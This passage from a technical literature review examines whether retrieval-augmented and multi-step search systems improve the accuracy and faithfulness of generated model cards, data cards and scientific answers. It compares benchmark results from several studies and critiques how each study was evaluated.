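Giving the model control doesn't reliably produce better searches. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared a model-directed system with a fixed pipeline. The model was better at rewriting queries, with an average ranking score of 55.6 against 52.8 for always inventing an answer. But it gained nothing from being able to search again:

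| System | Financial questions | Grammar forum |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Single search, then a reranker | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Invented answer, then a reranker | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| Model decides whether to search again | 43.4 | 44.4 |

The model searched again in only about 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents it then found were the same as before. A reranker, which needs no decisions from the model, did better than this model-directed system on both collections. The comparison would have been fairer if the model-directed system had also had a reranker.

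The model also had to decide whether to search. It did this almost perfectly for finance and grammar, but its recall on FEVER was only 49.3%. It must have skipped searches it needed, presumably judging half of the claims from memory. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low recall to unnecessary searches, but their system that always searches has a recall of 100%. A card generator shouldn't have this choice, because the model could then write fields from memory.

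*AgenticRAG* (2026) reports the most favourable results for model-directed search, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on collections like those a company might hold. On BRIGHT, a test where matching questions to the right documents takes reasoning, the model ranked a relevant document first far more often than a single search did (recall at 1 of 49.6% against 8.41%). On questions about long financial reports, it answered 92% correctly, close to the 94% it reached when given the right evidence. A single search does unusually badly on BRIGHT, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, and questions about one research paper are mostly easier.

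### How many rounds help

Aghajani Asl and colleagues ran FAIR-RAG with limits of one to four rounds, which gives the clearest view of what each round adds. The table shows the share of answers an LLM judge accepted as correct and the tokens used per question. HotpotQA questions need facts from several documents, while most TriviaQA questions need only one.

| Maximum rounds | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, tokens | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, tokens |
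|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.8% | 9,787 | 82.1% | 9,572 |
| 2 | 68.9% | 14,332 | 83.7% | 12,071 |
| 3 | 69.7% | 17,281 | 83.9% | 14,003 |
| 4 | 69.7% | 20,299 | 83.7% | 15,186 |

A standard single search scored 59.8% on HotpotQA and 79.5% on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, a second round of retrieval added 6.1 points, while a third added only 0.8 and used 21% more tokens. On TriviaQA, the second round added 1.6 points and later rounds added nothing.

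Aghajani Asl and colleagues go further and say that extra rounds harm simple questions. Their evidence is a second test in which a judge ranked the four answers to each question from best to worst. On TriviaQA, the average rank worsened steadily from 1.83 with one round to 3.39 with four, but the share of correct answers shows no such decline. Many TriviaQA questions finish in the first round whatever the limit, so the judge must often have been ranking four nearly identical answers, and the order in which it received them may have influenced the result. I would call the extra rounds there wasteful but not harmful.

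Any loop also needs a rule for stopping. Tang and colleagues note that this rule can end a search one round too early, which can't happen with a fixed sequence. FAIR-RAG stops when a language model judges the evidence sufficient. Another LLM judged this decision correct in 83.2% of cases on MuSiQue, a set of multi-document questions, 72.0% on HotpotQA, and only 54.4% on TriviaQA. Loops may therefore waste the most effort on questions like TriviaQA's, which have the least need for repeated retrieval.

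### The radiology study

The broadest comparison of single-pass and multi-step retrieval is *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025), which tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions. Its multi-step system extracts the key concepts from a question and plans a separate investigation for each answer option. It searches Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and rewrites its queries when needed. It then compiles a report with evidence for and against every option, which the model reads before choosing.

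| Method | Mean accuracy, 25 models |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67% |
| Single-pass retrieval | 69% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 75% |

The rise from 67% to 75% compares retrieving in several steps with no retrieval at all. Compared with a single pass, retrieving in several steps adds 6 of those 8 points.

A radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for 48 of the questions, rejecting any text with incorrect or off-topic content. On those 48, accuracy rose from 68% without retrieval to 81% with multi-step retrieval. Wind and colleagues don't give a single-pass figure for this subset, so we can't attribute all 13 points to the extra steps. By subtraction, accuracy on the other 56 questions rose from about 66% to about 70%. Good evidence clearly helped, but something else in the process also helped a little, perhaps considering each option in turn.

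Some of the gain may come from using a second language model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports, so a small model received a stronger model's interpretation of the evidence along with the evidence itself. The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Ministral-8B went from 47% to 66% and Mistral Large from 72% to 81%, while the six largest models showed no significant improvement as a group. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 86% to 88%. But the reports did contain useful information, because a radiologist who read them improved from 51% to 68%.

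The result was similar on a second set of 65 board-exam questions, where accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. On this set, only the small models improved significantly.

The average time per question rose from 54 seconds without retrieval to 324 seconds with the multi-step system. For Qwen 3-235B, it rose from 97 seconds to 1,703, or about 28 minutes, while the number of correct answers out of 104 rose by one. The study has no timings for single-pass retrieval, so it is unknown how much of the added time comes from the extra steps.

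### When one pass is enough

Tang and colleagues recommend a single retrieval pass as the default when questions are simple and the collection is well indexed. Many card fields involve simple questions. The licence, the languages and the training hardware are each usually in one place, if the documents contain them at all. A second pass makes sense for a field that depends on another document, like the base model's training data, or that combines facts from distant sections.

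A second search also makes sense when the first answer is "not found", because rewording the query is an easy way to check whether the retriever missed the fact. If that search fails too, FAIR-RAG's results suggest that a third will rarely help.

Retrieving in several steps uses more tokens, and these add up quickly over a whole card. *AgenticRAG* used 52,300 tokens per question on BRIGHT, 2.6 times as many as a single search, and 114,800 on the financial reports, 7.8 times as many. Letting the model send several queries at once reduced tool calls on one test from 6.79 to 4.79 per question, so some of the extra computation is avoidable.

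Even a short retrieval loop uses a lot of tokens compared with the length of a single paper. The average paper and README in Liu and colleagues' collection total about 12,000 tokens. FAIR-RAG, limited to three rounds, used 17,281 tokens for one HotpotQA question. At that rate, CardGen's 31 questions would take about 536,000 tokens, more than 40 times the combined length of the paper and README.

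## How accurate are the model and data cards these systems write?

Checking every statement in a card takes an expert a long time, so most studies of generated cards use quicker methods. They rank the cards alongside human-written ones, have language models grade them, or count how many fields contain text. These methods can produce opposite results for the same cards, so a study's findings depend heavily on who or what did the scoring.

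### Generated cards next to human ones

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared CardGen's output with human-written cards. Two annotators received eight cards for the same model, one written by a person and seven by CardGen running on different language models. The interface hid each card's author. The annotators ranked the cards on five qualities, and a card's score on each is 9 minus its rank. The table shows some of the average scores for a random sample of 50 cards.

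| Writer | Completeness | Accuracy | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.92 | 6.66 | 6.13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.28 | 6.56 | 6.75 |
| GPT-4 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 5.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 4.51 | 4.28 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.76 | 3.61 | 4.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.50 | 1.84 | 1.63 |

The human card's accuracy score of 6.66 means that it ranked 2.34 on average, between second and third of eight. The score doesn't show how many of the card's statements were right, since eight cards full of mistakes could have received the same scores.

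Claude 3 Opus and the human writers differed by only a tenth of a place in average rank for accuracy, too little to matter, while GPT-3.5 was about two places behind. The annotators agreed fairly well on average (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement varied a lot. Liu and colleagues write that human cards often did better on accuracy and references, although Claude 3 Opus beat the human cards on references. They take the human cards' better results as a sign that all the models hallucinate to some extent, which is very likely true.

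The human cards scored poorly on completeness partly because of how the test worked. Annotators judged completeness against the same 31 questions that CardGen answers one by one, and human cards often depart from that template. The human cards in the test set averaged about 700 words, while the generated ones usually had more than 4,000. Hugging Face staff had written these human cards for models whose developers never wrote one, so CardGen was being compared with careful outsiders, who know less about a model than the people who trained it.

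Some of the extra length was probably padding. Asked how much carbon training emitted, GPT-3.5 wrote 36 words on average and Llama 2 70B wrote 220. Few developers record these emissions, so most of the 220 words can't have had much of a source.

The comparison in *AdaQE-CG* used grades from 1 to 5, which are easier to interpret than ranks. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of producing a card:

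- **One pass**: a language model reads the paper and the web page, and writes the whole card at once.
- **Fixed questions**: CardGen's method.
- **AdaQE-CG**: the system rewrites its queries until it finds no more information, then fills gaps from similar cards.
- **Human**: annotators complete and correct a structured card with the paper at hand.

The table shows faithfulness scores from the two student groups (on 50 cards of each kind) and the two LLM judges. Each cell contains both groups' scores or both judges' scores.

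| Method | Model cards, students | Model cards, LLM judges | Data cards, students | Data cards, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.73, 2.94 | 4.02, 4.33 | 2.94, 2.76 | 4.10, 4.27 |
| Fixed questions | 3.29, 3.21 | 4.07, 4.36 | 3.08, 2.98 | 4.01, 4.07 |
| AdaQE-CG | 3.47, 3.31 | 4.08, 4.37 | 3.39, 3.15 | 4.26, 4.37 |
| Human | 3.69, 3.53 | 4.09, 4.26 | 3.79, 4.01 | 4.12, 4.19 |

The students and the LLM judges disagree about data cards. Both judges ranked AdaQE-CG's cards first, ahead of the human-written ones by 0.14 and 0.18 points, but both groups of students ranked the human-written cards first, by 0.40 and 0.86 points. On accuracy, the second group gave the human-written cards 3.57 and AdaQE-CG's 2.60.

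Zhang and colleagues state in their summary that the system's data cards surpass human-written ones, but only the LLM judges' ratings support this. The students' ratings deserve more weight, because the two student groups' ratings of faithfulness agreed much more closely than the two LLM judges' ratings did.

The students scored AdaQE-CG's model cards fairly close to the human cards, 0.22 points lower in both groups. AdaQE-CG beat fixed questions by only 0.18 and 0.10 points, which could be chance with 50 cards. Fixed questions beat a single pass by more, 0.56 and 0.27 points.

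Even the human cards scored well below 5. One reason may be that the annotators worked from structured cards that Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite had made from each Hugging Face description, and some of the model's mistakes remained.

### Faithful text with missing fields

*MetaGAI* is a much larger test. Zhang and colleagues began with 15,727 candidates and found 4,068 with a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page that linked to one another. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then discarded those where the three described different things, leaving 2,541 matched sets. Ten language models wrote cards from the paper alone. Three LLM judges graded a sample of 500, and a program measured completeness, the share of reference fields filled, on the whole set.

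| Model | Faithfulness, model cards | Faithfulness, data cards | Completeness, model cards | Completeness, data cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.50 | 4.33 | 0.786 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 4.14 | 0.216 | 0.556 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.10 | 3.93 | 0.194 | 0.511 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.08 | 3.88 | 0.181 | 0.443 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.97 | 3.81 | 0.734 | 0.464 |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B | 3.80 | 3.45 | 0.644 | 0.557 |
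| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.75 | 3.39 | 0.327 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.72 | 3.40 | 0.513 | 0.386 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.49 | 3.18 | 0.492 | 0.394 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 3.38 | 3.18 | 0.127 | 0.383 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 4.50 out of 5 for faithfulness on model cards but left about 21% of the reference fields empty. The empty fields do not lower the faithfulness score because the judges grade only what a model writes.

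The paper must have contained at least part of the answer for most of the fields that Qwen left empty. The reference cards also drew on the GitHub repository and the web page, but between 57% and 66% of the reference fields on model cards came from the paper alone. About 22% combined several sources, and only about 3.5% came from GitHub alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qwen has trouble finding facts scattered through a long text. Giving it the other sources as well hardly changed its quality scores.

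Across the ten models, those that were more faithful also tended to fill more fields, with a correlation of 0.77 on data cards and 0.21 on model cards. The paper describes the result as a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness, which may hold within a single model, since a model can be more or less cautious.

The four commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, score strangely low on completeness for model cards. GPT-5-Mini was credited with filling 56% of the fields on data cards but only 22% on model cards, and the other three drop similarly. These models read papers well enough to score highly on faithfulness, so they are very unlikely to have missed about four-fifths of the information. A technical cause seems more likely, such as field names that the scoring program didn't recognise, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss it.

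All ten models scored lower on faithfulness for data cards than for model cards, by between 0.16 and 0.36 points. Several of the twelve fields in this benchmark's data cards cover privacy, security, legal terms and maintenance plans. Most papers treat a dataset as a means to an experiment and contain little information on these topics. Average completeness across the models was above 0.7 for fields such as model details and performance, and below 0.5 for ethics and maintenance. The amount of information in the reference card explained about 31% of the variation between fields in how closely the generated text resembled the reference text.

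The ranking of the models is also open to doubt because some of them helped make the benchmark. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came first, had matched the sources and picked the evidence for every field of the reference cards. Another Qwen model wrote nearly two-thirds of the drafts that the editors chose. GPT-OSS-20B was one of the two editors, and larger Qwen and GPT-OSS models were two of the three judges.

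Model family alone can't explain the ranking, since Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did poorly. But the reference is partly based on how Qwen3-30B-A3B matched passages to headings, which may have given that model an advantage on completeness.

### Counting the errors

Toma and colleagues came closer to counting actual mistakes. They took 48 popular Hugging Face models with long cards, deleted the cards, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining text files and the paper, if there was one. Their system, MCGenie, has no retriever. It prompts Gemini to give a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files don't contain an answer.

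A jury of language models then checked each field against the files it cited. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted first, and GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%) and one to three wrong fields in each of the other 22, about 31 in total.

About a third of all fields were empty, almost exactly as many as in the human-written cards. That means the jury found errors in only about 3% of the fields that had any content, which would be an excellent result. It is probably too good, for several reasons:

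- Nobody checked the verdicts by hand.
- One of the jurors was the model that had written the cards.
- A field counted as wrong only if two jurors said so.
- The jurors read only the files that the card cited, so they couldn't notice a contradiction elsewhere in the repository.

The jury may be missing many of MCGenie's errors, judging by an easier task in the same paper. Toma and colleagues also built MCTidy, which is meant to move an existing card's text under standard headings without adding anything. They checked its output by hand and found made-up or misread content in 147 of 1,440 fields (10.2%). MCTidy ran on an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which may explain part of the difference between this rate and the jury's figure. Still, rearranging a finished card should cause fewer errors than writing one from raw files, so MCGenie's true error rate could easily be several times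 the jury's figure.

The researchers sorted the errors that the jury found into three types:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text misreports the file it cites | 60% | A wrong dataset size or learning rate |
| The text makes a claim that no file supports | 23% | Inferring a model's language from its name |
| The citation is missing or wrong | 17% | A correct number with a source that gives a different one |

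These shares are rough because they come from only about two dozen cases. In two of the citation errors, the cited file was missing only because the researchers had removed or shortened it before the jury's review.

The most common type of error is the hardest for a reader to notice, because the field has a proper citation and so looks well supported. A program could catch many of these errors by searching the cited file for the number. The second type includes guesses that may well be true. For example, a model called "llama-2-ko" probably specialises in Korean, even if its files don't mention it.

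### When the paper and the repository disagree

Some of MCGenie's mistakes came from sources that contradict each other. Its card for the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 lists 80 frequency channels as the encoder's input and cites the paper. The configuration file sets the number to 128. The card repeats the paper's figure accurately, but the paper describes the first Whisper models, and OpenAI changed the input for large-v3.

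The card for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens and cites both the configuration file and the paper. The configuration file contains that number, but the paper gives 250,680. The difference of exactly 200 suggests that the larger figure includes 200 places reserved for later use, in which case both numbers are correct but count different things.

An evaluator that checks only one of the two sources would pass the Whisper error and might flag the correct BLOOM figure. When the sources conflict, the configuration file should take precedence for facts about the files that people download, such as the input size or the number of layers, because the software uses it. For facts about what the developers did, such as how they filtered the training data, the paper is usually the better source if it describes the same version. If a system can't tell which source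 applies, it would be best to print both values with their sources, as in "80 (paper), 128 (configuration file)", so that readers know there is something to check.

A card generator also needs to identify which version of a model it is documenting before retrieving anything. Popular models often have several releases but only one paper, which describes the newest release least accurately.

### Cards without a paper or documentation

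Of the 48 repositories, 26 had a paper. Toma and colleagues removed it from those 26 and generated the cards again.

| Field | Empty with all files (48 models) | Empty without the paper (26 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | 0% | 0% |
| Preprocessing of training data | 15% | 15% |
| Training datasets | 35% | 65% |
| Ethical considerations | 31% | 69% |
| Recommendations | 23% | 77% |
| Evaluation results | 42% | 88% |
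| Citation | 58% | 100% |

The two columns cover different groups of models. The first includes 22 models without a paper, whose cards presumably had more gaps to begin with, so the effect on the other 26 was probably larger than the table suggests.

Some fields hardly changed because the information was in other files. The model type is easy to work out from the configuration file, and the tokenizer files describe how the developers prepared the text. The preprocessing field was empty in 12 of 34 cards when the system lacked the tokenizer files. General training details were missing from 12 of 46 cards without the configuration file, compared with 2 of 48 when the system had all its sources.

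This experiment also suggests that a high cosine similarity can't show that a card is good. The cards generated without a paper had lost most of their evaluation results, but their median similarity to the full versions was still 0.91. The same limitation applies to the study's comparison with human-written cards, where the generated cards had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, which Toma and colleagues interpret as high.

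NVIDIA's test removed even more, since it used no documentation files. Completion fell from 91% to 61% and accuracy from 76% to 28%. The 76% is for filled fields and the 28% is for "verifiable" ones, but NVIDIA doesn't state how many fields were verifiable.

On a card with 100 fields, the toolkit fills 91 with documentation and gets about 69 right. Without documentation, it fills 61 and gets between about 17 and 28 right. The lower figure applies if only the filled fields were verifiable, and the higher figure, which is 46% of the filled fields, applies if all 100 were.

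On either reading, more than half of the fields that the toolkit filled from code alone were not correct. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement that the toolkit marks a field as "not found" instead of guessing. It evidently marks some fields "not found" and guesses at others.

The standard results also contain an inconsistency. NVIDIA's table gives 92% accuracy for its Nemotron Nano 8B, 82% to 87% for three more of its own models, and about 80% for a group of models from other developers. Any average of these numbers would be higher than the 76% NVIDIA reports overall, so the table and the overall figure must come from different sets of models or different scoring. NVIDIA also doesn't mention deleting existing model cards before the test. If the toolkit could read them, part of its task was to rearrange a card that somebody had already written.

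### Which fields need a person

Work on extracting dataset documentation from papers gives the most detail about individual fields. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, described 12 datasets by hand from their papers, then had two language models do the same with retrieved passages. GPT-3.5 got 81% of the answers right and Flan-UL2 got 69%, counting "not in the paper" as right when the information was missing.

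GPT-3.5's accuracy varied widely from one question to another. It named the authors and funders correctly for all 12 datasets, but the place of collection for only 5 and the licence for only 1. The papers often gave a licence for the article itself, and the model reported that instead. It also mistook the authors' university for the place where they had collected the data. Nearly all of its unfaithful answers used text from the paper, so searching the paper for that text wouldn't have exposed them.

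These models are long out of date. *MOLE* (2025) extended the task to more than 30 attributes and seven language models, and *MeXtract* (2025) trained small models for the same task and added 21 papers with labelled information about models. The largest human check is *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in 30 fields for each of 102 dataset papers and 22 annotators compared the values with the papers. At least three annotators rated each value.

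Raters judged 83.4% of the values fully correct. Incomplete answers made up about 7% of all ratings, text in the wrong field about 3%, and hallucinations only 1.6%. The 83.4% figure may be slightly too high, because people accept a suggested answer more readily than they would write the same one themselves. Even so, hallucination seems to have become a minor problem when a good model is given the paper, and the most common fault is now an incomplete answer.

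The evidence suggests handling four groups of fields differently.

**Names, model type and main results** are fairly safe to generate because papers state them plainly. Arda and colleagues found a name, description and creator in over 99% of the papers they examined. A person should still check the numbers against the source, since misreported figures were the most common error in MCGenie's cards.

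**Licences and technical settings** should come from the repository, preferably copied by a program. If the licence can't be found, an empty field is better than a guess. MCGenie left the licence empty in 25 of 48 cards, compared with 14 of the human-written ones. This is probably because developers on Hugging Face usually declare the licence in the card file, which the researchers had deleted.

A person needs to review every sentence about intended users, ethics, motivation and limitations. When MCTidy rearranged existing cards, it added or misread content about intended users in 15 of 48 cards and about ethical considerations in another 15. It often listed researchers, developers, businesses and educators as the audience when the original card named only some of them or nobody. Stating who should use a model is a recommendation, so these additions introduce recommendations that the developer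 never made.

Information about maintenance plans, consent, privacy and collection dates usually has to come from the developer. Arda and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the papers they studied reported when the data were collected. A generator can list which of these fields are empty, so that the developer receives a short list of questions instead of a blank card.

A few fields in the template also need clearer definitions before people or generators can fill them in reliably. The annotators agreed on a dataset's publisher less often than chance would predict, because some named the website that hosts it, some the conference and some the authors' employer.

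## When does retrieved evidence make generated text more faithful?

To measure what retrieval adds, researchers have to run the same language model on the same questions with and without retrieved passages, and keep everything else fixed, including the instructions. If only the version with retrieval is told to decline questions it can't answer, that instruction alone will make it invent less.

A score that counts citations will be close to zero for a model without retrieved passages, even if its statements are true, because it has no passages to cite. Such a score measures whether readers can check the text, but not whether the content improved. Strictly speaking, a model that received no sources can't be faithful to them either. The better studies therefore compare answers written with and without retrieval against the same reference answers, and ignore citations. They also hide from raters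 whether an answer used retrieval, and check for effects of length, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes.

### One guideline, five models

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. The researchers wrote 50 questions on oral cancer from a 156-page German clinical guideline and gave them to five models with the same system prompt. In the retrieval condition, each model also received five passages from the guideline. The retriever merged a BM25 ranking with an embedding ranking and then reranked the results. Its recall at 5 was 92%.

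Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers without being told which condition they came from. A hallucination was any claim that contradicted the reference answer or established medical knowledge, or that contained made-up specifics, with or without a citation. Accuracy is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, no retrieval | With retrieval | Accuracy, no retrieval | With retrieval |
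|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| All five | 42% | 4% | 3.76 | 4.40 |

The number of answers with a hallucination fell from about 106 to 10 out of 250. The hallucination rate also fell on 25 more questions from the same guideline (from 32% to 1%) and on 20 questions from a guideline about jaw necrosis (from 40% to 4%).

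Retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, and longer answers contained more hallucinations, but the drop in hallucinations remained large after the researchers adjusted for length.

Blinding was less successful. Vollmer and colleagues deleted all source citations from the answers, but in 98.5% of cases three surgeons could still tell whether an answer had used the guideline. The researchers therefore treat the surgeons' ratings only as supporting evidence. They also acknowledge that the judge's close agreement with the surgeons doesn't prove the judge was unbiased, because it could have picked up on the same clues.

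The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size depends on how strict the scoring is. In an earlier round, surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% to 10.0% of the answers from the four open-weight models without retrieval and in 7.3% of those from a GPT-5 system that had the guideline, so that round showed no clear benefit. When the surgeons rescored the later answers, their overall rate was close to the judge's (16.5% and 18.2%), which suggests that they had become much stricter. The prompt probably also raised the 42%, because it included a request for the official grade of each recommendation "where possible", and a model without the guideline could only supply a grade from its training data or make one up.

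The reference answers also came from the document the retriever searched, so a model could lose points for advice that is standard in another country. This is a limitation for medicine but suits documentation, because a model card should agree with the model's own paper.

In another condition, the researchers skipped the retriever and gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly. Hallucinations fell to 0%, only one answer fewer than with ordinary retrieval. Accuracy changed more, rising from 4.44 to 4.96. DeepSeek scored 4.08 unaided, so ordinary retrieval achieved less than half the gain that came from supplying the correct section.

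Missed passages can't account for all of the remaining gap. If a recall of 92% means that the retriever failed on four of the 50 questions, those failures could lower the average by at most 0.32 points, and the gap is 0.52. DeepSeek must also have lost points on questions where it received the right passage, perhaps because the other four passages distracted it or because the chunk contained only part of the section.

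### OpenScholar: retrieval and the steps after it

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built a system that answers questions about the scientific literature from 45 million open-access papers. It does much more than retrieve:

1. The retriever collects passages from its own index of 234 million text blocks, from a keyword search of the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and from a web search.
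2. A reranker trained on scientific text keeps the best ten passages, or five if the question concerns a single paper. No paper can supply more than three.
3. The generator writes a draft with numbered citations and up to three comments on how to improve it, then revises the draft for each comment. A comment can start a new search.
4. The generator checks whether the statements that need a citation have a supporting one, and adds those that are missing.

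The generator is GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, or a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained for the task on about 130,000 examples. Many of these came from the system's own drafts, comments and revisions.

In the best-known result, GPT-4o had to name its sources from memory, and 78.7% of the papers it listed in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine did not exist. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 78–90%.) OpenScholar's 8B version invented none. But OpenScholar cites its passages by number, and every passage comes from a real paper, so it could hardly have invented one, though a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it.

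The researchers also tested each generator with retrieval but without the later steps. This shows how much of the improvement comes from the passages. In the table, citation F1 combines citation precision and recall into one score from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Generator | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical yes/no questions, % correct | Llama 8B | 61.5 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
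| | Llama 70B | 69.5 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Computer science answers, correctness score | Llama 8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| | Llama 70B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
| Computer science answers, citation F1 | Llama 8B | 0.0 | 26.1 | 47.9 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.0 | 24.5 | 45.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |

The yes/no questions are the fairest test of retrieval, because citations don't affect the score. Plain retrieval added 8 to 14 points, and the later steps added at most about 2 more.

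The correctness score for computer science is harder to interpret because general qualities, including citations and excerpts, make up 40% of it. This gives answers with retrieved passages an advantage regardless of their content. For citation F1, only the last two columns can be compared fairly, because the generator has passages to cite in both. In that comparison, the full system gained 8 to 22 points. So plain retrieval was enough to get more answers right, and the later steps mostly improved how well citations matched statements.

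To find out which steps were responsible, Asai and colleagues removed them one at a time and scored the computer science answers again:

| Step removed | 8B version, correctness | 8B version, citation F1 | GPT-4o version, correctness | GPT-4o version, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Extra training | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
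| Comments and revision | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Reranking, which happens before the generator starts writing, had by far the largest effect on citations. Commenting and revising improved GPT-4o's citations, but the small model's were slightly better without these steps. The final citation check added about 4 points for the small model and 9 for GPT-4o.

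The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), reports that OpenScholar was 6.1% ahead of GPT-4o in correctness, which matches the gap between the 8B version and GPT-4o without retrieval. Access to the papers explains this lead, since GPT-4o with plain retrieval scored 52.4, slightly more than the specialised 8B model's 51.1.

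The release also describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. With a citation F1 of 40 to 48, many of its citations still fail the test. But the test checks each sentence separately, so a sentence can fail just because its citation is in the next one.

Experts also compared GPT-4o's answers with answers that other experts had spent about an hour writing. They preferred GPT-4o's answer in 31.9% of comparisons when it ran without retrieval and in 70.0% when it ran inside OpenScholar. In their written reasons, they mentioned coverage about three times as often as citations (29% and 9%), so the preference is mostly evidence that retrieval makes answers more complete.

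### Encyclopedia articles written from papers

Writing an article under fixed headings is closer to documentation than answering questions is. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested this kind of writing with WikiCrow, a system that writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. For each heading, such as a gene's structure or function, WikiCrow sends a request to PaperQA2, a multi-step retrieval system. PaperQA2 searches for papers, ranks their chunks, and has a language model summarise each promising chunk and score its relevance. It can also follow citations to other papers or search again before writing. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

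WikiCrow generated articles for 240 genes that already had a reasonably full Wikipedia page. Experts then graded statements from WikiCrow and Wikipedia without being told where each came from. The percentages are based on 171 valid statements from WikiCrow and 169 from Wikipedia.

| Statement | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the source supports it | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited, but the source doesn't support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
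| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Some of the unsupported statements were true but had the wrong citation. Skarlinski and colleagues read all the unsupported statements and found 12 in WikiCrow (7% of its valid statements) and 26 in Wikipedia (15%) whose content contradicted the cited sources or went beyond them. These percentages are a fairer estimate of how often the text itself was unfaithful.

This is strong evidence that a system with retrieval can write well-supported reference articles, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the system was compared with volunteers rather than with the same language model working from memory. Skarlinski and colleagues expect GPT-4 alone to hallucinate far more, which is very likely, but they didn't test it. Wikipedia's gene pages may also be easier to beat than careful documentation. In the tests of model and data cards, human raters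 still found the human-written cards more faithful.

The tests of PaperQA2 are more informative about what makes retrieval work. They used LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Accuracy rose significantly when a strong model summarised and scored the retrieved chunks. When GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 70B did this, accuracy was lower than with no summaries, so a weak model in the middle of a pipeline can reduce accuracy even when the retrieved evidence is good.

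A later test, *CURIE* (2025), had language models write entries for the Error Correction Zoo, a catalogue of error-correcting codes, from the papers that introduced the codes. An expert read about 20 of the entries. They captured most of the key facts, including a performance figure missing from the human-written entry. But much of the text in a typical entry was padding and some of it was made up, so giving these models the right paper was evidently not enough to keep them faithful to it.

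### Results with newer models

Most of these generators date from 2024, and newer models can recall more facts from their training. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) tested whether newer models still need retrieval by having GPT-5.4 answer 91 LitQA2 questions without the multiple-choice options. The model answered from memory, with web search, or with Librarian, a search system for life-science papers. Librarian turns a question into up to seven keyword queries, ranks the paragraphs of the papers it finds, and uses a language model to select the relevant sentences.

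| Evidence | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Web search | 70.3% | 22.0% | 7.7% |
| Librarian | 78.9% | 16.7% | 4.4% |

When GPT-5.4 worked from memory, it answered every question and got more than four out of five wrong. Web search removed most of those errors. Librarian's advantage over web search is about eight questions, so it is much less certain.

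These questions favour retrieval about as strongly as any could. LitQA2 asks about obscure findings in recent papers and excludes questions that could be answered from another source. The Librarian test used only the questions whose paper was available in full in the database Librarian searches. On questions like these, a much newer model still did poorly without the papers.

Other recent reports found similar results but give less detail. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested several models on LitQA2 with and without a PaperQA2 tool that contained all the relevant papers, and found that the tool "dramatically lifts performance". *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder, open-answer version of the test and found that tools helped current models to varying degrees. Those tools included code execution as well as web search, so the gains don't all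 come from retrieval.

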